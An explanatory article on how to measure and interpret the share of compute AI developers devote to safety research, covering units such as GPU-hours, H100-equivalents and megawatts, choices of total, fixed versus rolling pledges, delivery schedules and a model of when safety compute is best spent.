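# Measuring the compute devoted to AI safety research

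## How computing power is counted

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. AI companies sometimes state what share of their compute goes to safety research, usually as a percentage. The best-known example is the Superalignment pledge of 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under human control. Fortune (2024) later reported that the team OpenAI set up for this purpose never got that compute, citing a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work.

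How much compute the pledge amounted to depends on how one counts, and there are several ways to count.

### Capacity and compute delivered

Capacity is the amount of computing power available at a moment, measured in chips or in the electrical power they draw. Compute delivered is the work those chips do over a period, usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip that Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells.) A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 chips running at full use for a year deliver 8.76 million GPU-hours. If they are idle half the time, they deliver 4.38 million, but the capacity is still 1,000 chips.

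Suppose a company with those 1,000 chips lends 200 of them to its safety team for one month. During that month it could truthfully say that 20% of its capacity goes to safety. Over the year, the team gets about 146,000 GPU-hours, or 1.7% of what the chips can deliver.

Multiplying a company's year-end chip count by the hours in a year overstates the computing power it had available if the count grew during the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's capacity was equivalent to about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Multiplying the later figure by 8,760 hours gives about 15 billion chip-hours for 2025. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate through the year, OpenAI had at most about 7.9 billion, because many of the chips arrived late in the year.

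### Operations, GPU-hours and dollars

The most basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers use it to measure the size of a training run. For instance, Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Getting from operations to GPU-hours takes two more numbers, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak which the job really achieves (its utilisation). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the conversion:

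cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The terms before the price give the number of GPU-hours. The calculation uses 989 trillion operations per second for a chip with the H100's peak speed, and assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 8 million to 18.7 million GPU-hours, which would cost $16 million to $37 million at $2 an hour.

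The choice of unit affects safety shares because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than big training runs. Denain and Wu mention waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging as reasons. If a safety team mostly runs experiments, its share of the company's compute will be larger in GPU-hours or dollars than in operations.

### H100-equivalents, and why the measure matters

Epoch AI estimates that chips last roughly three to six years, so most fleets mix several generations, and a simple chip count ignores the differences in their performance. Computing power is therefore usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. ("8-bit" is the precision with which the chip stores each number.) Google's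 TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper. Counting 8-bit rather than 16-bit operations seldom changes the ratios between chips, but measuring something other than operations can change them a good deal. Among Nvidia's older chips, for example, the H200 is essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100 with the same processing performance, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, so one H200 counts as one H100 by operations. But the H200 has more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200 and 3.35 for the H100. The H200 also rents for more, at $1.60 an hour against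 $1.30 in the August 2025 survey prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Now take an imaginary developer with 4,000 H100s and 1,000 H200s, which gives all the H200s to its safety team.

| Measure | One H200 in H100s | The 1,000 H200s in H100s | Safety team's share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations | 1.00 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Rental price | 1.23 | 1,231 | 23.5% |
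| Memory bandwidth | 1.43 | 1,433 | 26.4% |

Operations are a reasonable measure of how useful a chip is for training. Memory matters more when a finished model is producing text, and Epoch AI recently built a separate index for that work that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by the new index, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

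The effect grows with the chip's age. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an earlier study, found that operations per second double about every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubles only every 4.1 years. At those rates, a chip four years older than the H100 would count as 0.30 of an H100 by operations and 0.51 by bandwidth. A safety team using older chips would therefore appear to have a much larger share of compute by bandwidth than by operations.

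Computing power has not always been counted in H100s. A 2024 press report quoted in Willison (2024) put the servers OpenAI rented from Microsoft at the equivalent of 350,000 A100s, the chips that preceded the H100. Comparing that figure with a later one in H100s requires choosing a conversion rate.

### Megawatts

Companies often describe their computing capacity by the electrical power it draws. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time this way. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts (200 megawatts) at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

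A power figure may cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much with cooling included. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI meant only the equipment. The number of H100-equivalents also depends on the chip's generation. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of computing equipment runs about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal about 1,210. That is why OpenAI's power tripled in each of the two years while its H100-equivalents roughly quadrupled. With these uncertainties included, the model converts 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

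As a cross-check, computing power can be estimated from spending, by dividing a company's yearly rate of spending on compute by the hourly rental price times 8,760 hours. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at the end of 2024 was about 209,000 H100-equivalents, based on spending of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour. For OpenAI, the spending and power methods agree closely at the end of 2025 (1.64 million and 1.74 million H100-equivalents) but not at the end of 2024 (506,000 and 384,000).

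Comparisons between companies also depend on the measure used. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet had around three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of that year. The power estimate comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it warrants some caution, but both figures could be right. If much of Anthropic's capacity came online late in the year, its spending for 2025 would be low relative to its December capacity. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google would have a similar effect.

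### What a developer uses its compute for

The final training run, the single run that produces a released model, is the most visible use of compute but a fairly small one. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that had just published their accounts in order to list on the stock exchange. This is a sample of only three companies, and the error bars are wide, but in each case most of the money went elsewhere.

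Most of the compute went to other research. Developers run small and medium-sized experiments to find out which ideas work before they commit to a big run, and they train models that they never release. They generate synthetic data by running existing models to write training material for later ones. They also run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone do serious harm. A newer use is running AI systems as researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, guesses that in 2027 a leading company would use 5–10% of its compute for this, 35% for the experiments those systems would run, and 20% for synthetic data.

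Many writers, including Epoch AI, use "training compute" to mean only the final training run. By that definition, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, counting experiments.

Outside research, the main use of computing power is inference, which means running a finished model to answer its users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's 2024 computing bill was about $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for inference. Those totals are based on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and the $5 billion also depends on a guess that OpenAI was spreading some research costs over two years. In 2025, spending was split roughly evenly between the two categories.

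Monitoring is hard to classify. A developer may run a second model that checks conversations for signs of misuse or watches what its own AI agents are doing. This work is done for safety, but it grows with the number of customers, and a company could just as easily book it as a product cost. The last category is idle capacity. Some chips are always waiting for the next job or for someone to fix a failed one, and a company on a long rental contract pays for those hours too.

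### Owned, rented and not yet running

"Our compute" can mean several things. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use a share of their parent companies' very large fleets. The size of that share is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had about 46% of Google's running AI compute at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. A promise of a given percentage of "Google's compute" would therefore be much larger than a promise of the same percentage of "DeepMind's compute".

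Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and it is unclear whether the chips that run them should count toward the developer's compute. Anthropic pays for these chips, which are perhaps a tenth of its total compute. OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft, and counting them might increase its fleet by up to a quarter. A developer may be unable to move such chips to research, which seems a good reason to leave them out of the total when calculating safety's share of compute, though a company could defend either choice.

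A company may also have bought or contracted for chips that it cannot use yet. Epoch AI estimates that only 3.4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes months. Contracted capacity can take longer to become available. In 2025 Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal for cloud capacity with CoreWeave, whose chief executive said it would come online in 2026. At the end of 2025, that capacity counted as secured compute, meaning that Meta had obtained the rights to it, but it was probably doing little or no work.

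### What a compute claim has to state

A safety share is the compute that a developer counts as safety research over a stated period, divided by a stated total for that period. A reader needs five facts from the developer to calculate it.

1. The work counted. "Safety" might mean one team's experiments, or it might also take in evaluations and the monitoring of customers.
2. The total, which could be a single training run, all research compute or the whole fleet, along with the unit. In OpenAI's case research was about half of the 2025 fleet, so 20% of research compute would have been about 10% of everything.
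3. The baseline date, if the total is compute held up to some day. Reports tend to lose this one: the South China Morning Post described the Superalignment pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", without the "to date". For a company whose capacity quadruples in a year, those two words can matter more than the percentage.
4. The window, meaning the period over which the company will deliver the amount. The same number of GPU-hours is a large effort in one year and a modest one over four.
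5. Whether the figure is an allocation, compute that the company has budgeted for a team or purpose, or compute that the team went on to use. A team can leave part of its budget unspent, or find that the chips went to somebody else.

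## Share of what: one training run, research compute, or the whole fleet

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 units of capacity running all year. Serving customers takes 400 units, research takes 500, and 100 sit idle. Of the 500 research units, 60 go to the final training run. The developer has also signed contracts for another 1,000 units that its suppliers have not delivered yet. Its safety research uses 30 units.

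| Total | Units | Safety's 30 units as a percentage | Who outside the company could estimate the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 60 | 50% | Researchers who can infer how the company trained the model |
| Research compute | 500 | 6% | Readers of detailed company accounts |
| Compute in use | 900 | 3.3% | Almost nobody |
| Fleet | 1,000 | 3% | Researchers working from power, spending or chip sales |
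| Secured compute | 2,000 | 1.5% | Readers of contracts and filings, roughly |

The largest percentage is 33 times the smallest, and all of them are true. A developer reporting on its past work gets the most flattering percentage by using the smallest total. When a developer promises a given percentage, a larger total commits it to more compute. Promising 20% would mean 12 units if the total is the final run, 100 if it is research compute, 200 if it is the fleet and 400 if it is secured compute.

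### The final training run

The 50% is a ratio rather than a share, because the 30 safety units are not part of the 60 that train the model. It can therefore exceed 100%. If the safety team used 90 units, the developer could report 150%.

Comparing safety compute with a single training run lets the public judge the safety effort against a model they have heard of, and outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a final run without the developer's help. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Those ranges imply between 86 million and 396 million GPU-hours, so even a good outside estimate of one run can be uncertain by a factor of more than four.

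More importantly, this total leaves out most research compute. Suppose OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax had each put 6% of their research compute into safety. Denain and Wu's figures for the share of research spending that goes to final runs imply that OpenAI could then have reported safety compute equal to 63% of its final-run compute, Z.ai 49% and MiniMax 27%. OpenAI would look the most committed only because it spent the most on experiments and other research for each dollar of final training.

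The total also depends on which models it includes. Hailuo 02, a video model, accounted for about 40% of the compute in MiniMax's final runs. Leaving out the Hailuo family cuts final runs from 22.6% of MiniMax's research spending to 12.2%, though 12.2% is too low because the denominator still includes the research behind Hailuo. The total can also shrink from one model to the next, as it did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which would raise a developer's ratio even if it did no more safety work.

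### Research compute

Research compute is probably the best total for judging a company's research priorities, because teams that want chips for safety experiments usually compete for them with teams trying to make models more capable. This total leaves out the compute used to serve customers, and the company decides what counts as research.

The total can be uncertain, as OpenAI's 2024 figures show. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for training and research includes $3 billion for training. The rest is a reported yearly research charge of $1 billion, which Epoch AI doubled on the guess that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. If OpenAI was spreading it over three, the total would be $6 billion. A $300 million safety programme would be 6% of the first total and 5% of the second.

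Under the two-year assumption, roughly 7% of OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill for 2024 went to final runs, 66% to other research and 26% to inference. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguished "training" from "research", so it can't break down the 66% further.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the disclosure document that US regulators require before a company lists its shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

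Internal use is hard to classify. When a researcher has an AI agent write code for an experiment, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is research. The amounts are no longer trivial. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. If a developer counts this as research compute, safety's share falls unless safety researchers use agents just as heavily.

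Even audited accounts can miss part of the total. Denain and Wu point out that Z.ai's filing reports what the company paid outside suppliers for research compute but doesn't separate out the cost of hardware the company owns. Using that figure as the denominator would somewhat overstate the safety share.

Google DeepMind's research compute is even harder to estimate because the company publishes no accounts of its own. Its parent, Alphabet, reported $16.76 billion in expenses for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly for shared AI research but also for legal and philanthropic costs. Epoch AI takes this figure as weak evidence that DeepMind had something like a million H100-equivalents for research at the end of that year.

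### Compute in use and the whole fleet

In the example, leaving out the 100 idle units raises the safety share only from 3% to 3.3%. Half the fleet would have to be idle for the share to double. But a company could still report a slightly higher share by excluding idle chips, and outsiders would struggle to check how many were idle, because a data centre's power capacity and a long-term rental bill are the same whether or not the chips are busy.

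Idle chips are also usually allocated to a particular group. If 50 of the 100 idle units are research chips waiting for their next job, the developer could reasonably count 550 units of research compute, and safety's share of that would be 5.5%.

The fleet is the total that outsiders have studied most closely. Epoch AI describes its estimates as compute that developers "use", but they cover capacity that is up and running, with no deduction for idle hours, so in practice they measure the fleet. These are its figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

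| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
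| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its known data centres |

SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, has the narrowest interval. It did most of its computing at two sites in Memphis, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute at about 1.19 million H100-equivalents by multiplying about 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The second number depends on how much of the power runs Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI's central guess is about half, but raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. One physical check is an Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, which alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

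The estimates for the two labs inside larger companies depend much more on judgement. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half, mainly through business customers using Gemini, and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind a total of 46% of the 3.42 million H100-equivalents that Google had running. Meta also uses its chips to run large recommendation systems for its feeds and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of how the company divides them "pretty rough".

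Suppose one of these labs disclosed that it used 50,000 H100-equivalents for safety research but gave no total. For OpenAI that would be 2.9% of the fleet, with a range of 2.3% to 4.0% across the interval. For DeepMind it would be 3.2%, with a range of 2.0% to 5.0%, or 1.5% if the total were Google's whole running fleet. Outsiders can therefore turn an absolute amount into a useful rough share, but they can't do much with a bare percentage because they can't check whether the developer really used the number of chips it implies.

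### Secured compute

Secured compute is the furthest from anything a safety team could use today. When OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre programme, in January 2025, it committed to securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 29 April, announced that the company had already passed 10 gigawatts, adding more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. The secured capacity consisted of signed contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

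Much less capacity was running. OpenAI's last disclosed total was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published twelve days before the announcement, found 0.6 gigawatts operating at the programme's seven US sites, all of it in Abilene, Texas, out of more than 9 planned. Epoch AI expected five of the other sites to be finished at the end of 2028 and had no date for the sixth. Outside forecasts put OpenAI's running capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would be a little over half of what it had under contract in April.

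If OpenAI's safety research used 3% of 1.9 gigawatts, that would be 57 megawatts, or less than 0.6% of the 10 gigawatts. The comparison is rough because the 1.9 gigawatts probably covers only computing equipment, and OpenAI didn't specify what the 10 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI estimates that one Texas site needs about 2 gigawatts in total to run 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. If the 10 gigawatts covers whole facilities, the same ratio implies about 7 gigawatts of equipment, and the safety share would be about 0.8%.

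The total also changes when the company signs or abandons a deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* lists projects that OpenAI had paused or given up, including an expansion in Abilene and a site in Norway. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease was about as large as the total OpenAI had announced in April. If OpenAI counts it as secured, a safety team with the same chips as before would have about half its earlier share of secured compute.

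An amended S-1 put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By Epoch AI's count, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take more than 22 years to spend the committed total. Dividing one year's safety spending by that total would give a tiny and fairly meaningless percentage, because the total covers many years.

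Some of these contracts are firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, but it can cancel its SpaceXAI agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Excluding that agreement would cut about 15% from the roughly $800 billion total that Tom's Hardware calculated from the original filing. The filing includes no gigawatt figures and no breakdown by type of chip, so outsiders can't easily convert the dollars into compute.

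Companies have used "secure" loosely. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced five new Stargate sites and said they put it ahead of schedule to "secure" the full 10 gigawatts, though work had barely started at most of them. A developer has reason to count every such site when raising money, but as few as possible if it has promised a percentage of its secured compute to a safety team.

### When new chips go to customers

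If the imaginary developer's 1,000 contracted units arrive and all go to serving customers, research still has 500 units and safety still has 30, so safety's share of research compute stays at 6%. But the fleet doubles to 2,000 units, so safety's share of the fleet drops from 3% to 1.5%.

OpenAI's compute bill grew from $6.8 billion in 2024 to about $16.3 billion in 2025, while the share spent on research and training fell from about three-quarters to half. If OpenAI had spent a steady 6% of its research compute budget on safety (a made-up figure), safety spending would have risen from $300 million to about $490 million but fallen from 4.4% to 3.0% of the total compute bill.

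Anthropic's compute spending shifted the other way. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, serving paying customers took at most 44% of it in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, while training, research and internal use rose from at least 51% to at least 66%. A safety allocation held at 6% of that second category would have grown from 3.1% to 4.0% of the company's compute. Critics who tracked only the fleet share would have concluded that Anthropic was doing more for safety and OpenAI less, even though their policies were identical.

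If the concern is that capabilities research is outpacing safety research, a steady safety share of research compute is somewhat reassuring, and growth in customer traffic doesn't obviously weaken that reassurance. Safety's share of the whole fleet is still useful to know because the split between research and serving customers can change. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split. Chips that serve customers this month could train a new model the next, and would then count toward the total that safety research is compared with.

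### A share of the budget

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called on technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Much of a research budget pays for things other than compute. OpenAI had $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $8 billion of that to compute. Staff are a large part of the rest. Epoch AI's breakdowns of AI companies' spending also include pay in shares, which adds to a budget without using cash.

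A third of $19 billion is $6.3 billion. How much compute that would have meant depends on how the safety teams spent it:

- With the same mix of people and chips as the rest of OpenAI's research, safety would have had a third of research compute, and about a sixth of all compute.
- With only 10% of the money going on compute, it would have had about 8% of research compute.
- With all of it going on compute, it would have had 79%.

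A company could meet the call to spend a third of the budget on safety while giving safety research a small share of its chips. That might be sensible, because some safety research, such as interviewing experts about what a dangerous model could do, needs many people and few chips. But if a team is waiting for chips to run its experiments, a larger budget helps only if the money can buy more chips.

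The imaginary developer shows the gap on a smaller scale. If each unit of research compute costs $1 million a year and the developer spends another $500 million on research staff and data, its research budget is $1 billion. If safety's 30 units come with $120 million of salaries and other costs, safety accounts for $150 million, or 15% of the budget, while its share of research compute is still 6%.

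Even in a budget that covers only compute, safety's share of the money can differ from its share of the chips, because prices differ. Rijo reports that Anthropic had $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute bill for the quarter, and that this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. Suppose the imaginary developer gets half of its 500 research units on long contracts at $1 million each and rents the other half at short notice for $2 million each. Safety's 30 units would account for 4% of the spending on research compute if they were all on long contracts and 8% if they were all short-term rentals.

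## Fixed dates, moving baselines and multi-year windows

Suppose the imaginary developer, whose fleet has 1,000 units of capacity, promises 20% of its compute to safety research for four years. That is 200 units on the first day, but the amount in the fourth year depends on the baseline.

With a fixed date, the developer sets aside 20% of the compute it holds on the day of the promise, and the safety team's share stays at that amount however large the fleet becomes. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which covered compute "secured to date", used this kind of baseline. With a rolling total, the developer applies the percentage to the compute it uses in each quarter or year, so the safety team's compute grows with the fleet. With a capability trigger, the share takes effect when AI models reach a stated level of ability, so nobody knows the date in advance.

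### How a fixed pledge shrinks

Let C be the fleet's capacity on the baseline date, and let the fleet grow by a factor g each year, so that it has C × g^t units after t years. Adding up that capacity over a window of T years (an integral) gives all the compute the fleet delivers:

total compute = C × (g^T − 1) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the developer pledges a share s of its starting capacity, the safety team holds s × C units throughout and receives s × C × T. When we divide that by the total, C cancels:

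safety share = s × T × ln(g) ÷ (g^T − 1)

For a 20% pledge over four years and a fleet that triples every year, the numerator is 0.2 × 4 × ln 3, or about 0.88, and the denominator is 3⁴ − 1, or 80, so the safety share is 1.1%. If the fleet grows by 50% a year instead, the share is 8.0%.

| Fleet's yearly growth | Average fleet over four years (start = 1) | Safety share over four years | Safety share on the last day |
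|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 2.5 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 times | 5.4 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 3 times | 18.2 | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| 4 times | 46.0 | 0.43% | 0.08% |

The safety share is 20% divided by the average fleet size, measured as a multiple of the original fleet, so it depends heavily on the growth rate. After four years, a fleet that triples annually is 81 times its original size, while one that grows by half each year is about 5 times. The faster fleet also provides 68% of its four-year compute in the fourth year, when the 200 units are a negligible share of the fleet.

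Tripling is a realistic rate for recent years. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months (cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, which would reduce the pledge to 0.8%. OpenAI's power capacity grew at about the same rate in 2024 and 2025, and its H100-equivalents grew faster.

Because those last two rates differ, the safety team's share depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the team keeps the same chips for four years, its share shrinks as fast as the fleet's H100-equivalents grow. If it keeps the same number of megawatts and the developer replaces the team's chips with new ones, its share shrinks only as fast as the fleet's power grows. If H100-equivalents grow fourfold a year and power grows threefold, the team would finish with 0.08% of the fleet in the first case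 and 0.25% in the second.

A fixed pledge looks better if it is a share of secured compute, which includes chips not yet delivered. For the imaginary developer, that would mean 400 units, and the four-year share at threefold growth would be 2.2%. The pledge also looks better over a short window, since the same 200 units would be 11% of the compute delivered in the first year.

### Rolling totals and minimum shares

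If the imaginary developer triples its fleet each year and gives safety a rolling 20%, the safety team receives about 14,600 unit-years over the four years (a unit-year is one unit running for a year). Under the fixed pledge, also 20%, it receives 800, about one-eighteenth as much.

Even a rolling share tends to lag, because teams need their budgets in advance and the developer learns the total only afterwards. If a developer's compute triples every year, a safety team budgeted 20% of the previous quarter's compute gets 15.2% of current compute, and one budgeted 20% of the previous year's gets 6.7%. A fixed baseline is the extreme case, in which the developer never updates the total.

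The length of the accounting period also matters, because a developer that promises a yearly average can take chips from its safety team for a big training run and make up the difference months later. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies could publish every two weeks how they divided their compute, which would make this much harder.

Some proposals turn the rolling share into a legal minimum. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists ideas for slowing the leading American developers. The group spent most of a week on them and presents them as less polished than its longer scenario, AI 2040. One idea is to set minimum shares of compute, for example at least 70% for serving customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which would leave no more than 5% for making models more capable.

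The imaginary developer currently uses 900 of its 1,000 units, with 400 for customers, 30 for safety and 470 for other research. If these minimums applied to the 900 units in use, customers would need 630 and safety 225, so other research would fall from 470 units to 45. The developer could not meet the minimums if they applied to the whole fleet, because 70% and 25% of 1,000 leave only 50 units and 100 are idle. A rule of this kind therefore has to specify how to treat idle chips, even though they hardly affected the safety share in the earlier example.

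Dean and Larsen's example is milder. Capabilities research takes 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it, while 51% serves customers.

Minimum shares set how much compute goes to safety research, but nobody knows how much protection that compute provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares them with another of the AI Futures Project's ideas, a cap on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may impose per month (1% in the example). Fixed shares determine when each new level of capability arrives, and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A cap limits the risk and lets the dates vary, so the delay is longer if safety research proves less productive. Shares are much easier to enforce because a regulator would measure chips rather than the probability of catastrophe.

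### Schedules

A pledge of a fixed amount over several years also needs a schedule. The table shows three ways the imaginary developer could deliver its 800 unit-years while its fleet triples every year. Each percentage is a share of that year's compute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, unit-years | 1,820 | 5,461 | 16,384 | 49,153 |
| Even | 200 (11%) | 200 (3.7%) | 200 (1.2%) | 200 (0.4%) |
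| Front-loaded | 400 (22%) | 200 (3.7%) | 120 (0.7%) | 80 (0.2%) |
| Back-loaded | 20 (1.1%) | 60 (1.1%) | 180 (1.1%) | 540 (1.1%) |

The back-loaded schedule gives safety a steady 1.1% of the fleet, so a developer could follow it without ever deciding to delay, just by letting safety compute grow with the fleet. Halfway through the window, the safety team would have received a tenth of the promised compute.

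If the developer never stated yearly amounts, nobody could show at that point that it had broken its promise. Even if it had delivered nothing after three years, it could still deliver all 800 unit-years in the fourth by giving safety 1.6% of that year's compute. In principle it could wait even longer, because by the end of the window the whole fleet would deliver 800 unit-years in less than four days. Without growth, that would take the whole fleet almost ten months. So the faster a fleet grows, the longer a developer can put off a fixed pledge, and the less an outsider can conclude from seeing no progress.

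Critics could reasonably say that such a developer was unlikely to keep its promise. But unless it announced that it was giving up, they couldn't show a breach until the window closed, too late to get the compute to the researchers who needed it. A developer can fix this by stating cumulative minimums. Even the back-loaded schedule would then commit it to 20 unit-years after one year, 80 after two and 260 after three, and someone could check each figure.

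Back-loading also creates a staffing problem, because a team that had 20 units in its first year and gets 540 in its fourth needs enough researchers and engineers to use them.

### Early compute or late compute

There are good reasons to spend safety compute late. It takes less away from other work, since 200 units are 11% of the imaginary developer's compute in the first year and 0.4% in the fourth. Later experiments can use stronger models, and some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers may not exist in weaker ones. Knowledge from older models can go out of date. Better AI systems can also help with the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks current models already let safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years ago.

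The main reason to devote compute to safety research early is that the research protects only the models that come after it. Compute delivered in the fourth year can't help with a dangerous model that arrives in the third. Research also takes time, which extra chips only partly shorten. In Gan's simulated scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times more dangerous than the monthly cap allows. With all of a developer's compute going to safety research, each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months, more time than a developer would have if it saved its safety work for the last year.

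Growing compute also makes it easier to do the safety work first. In the same scenario, compute quadruples every year and capability research normally takes half of it. A developer that spent a year on safety could then follow its original research plan with one eighth of its larger fleet, which would be as many chips as half of the previous year's fleet. It would reach every milestone a year late and could use the remaining chips for customers and more safety research.

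Part of this disagreement is about whether a safety team needs a certain amount of compute or a certain share of the total. If 200 units let the team run the experiments it needs, a fixed pledge stays useful as the fleet grows. If its work has to keep pace with a growing capabilities programme, the team falls further behind each year under the same pledge.

### A model of when to spend

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the timing question using a single developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. A regulator chooses the division that minimizes the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over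 AI, subject to two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have had during the period, and no new level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

The main assumptions are these:

- Without any intervention the period lasts 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and capability research, safety research and customers get 50%, 5% and 45% of it.
- The probability of catastrophe is then 75%, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan also tries 25%.
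- Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion. The knowledge doesn't go out of date.
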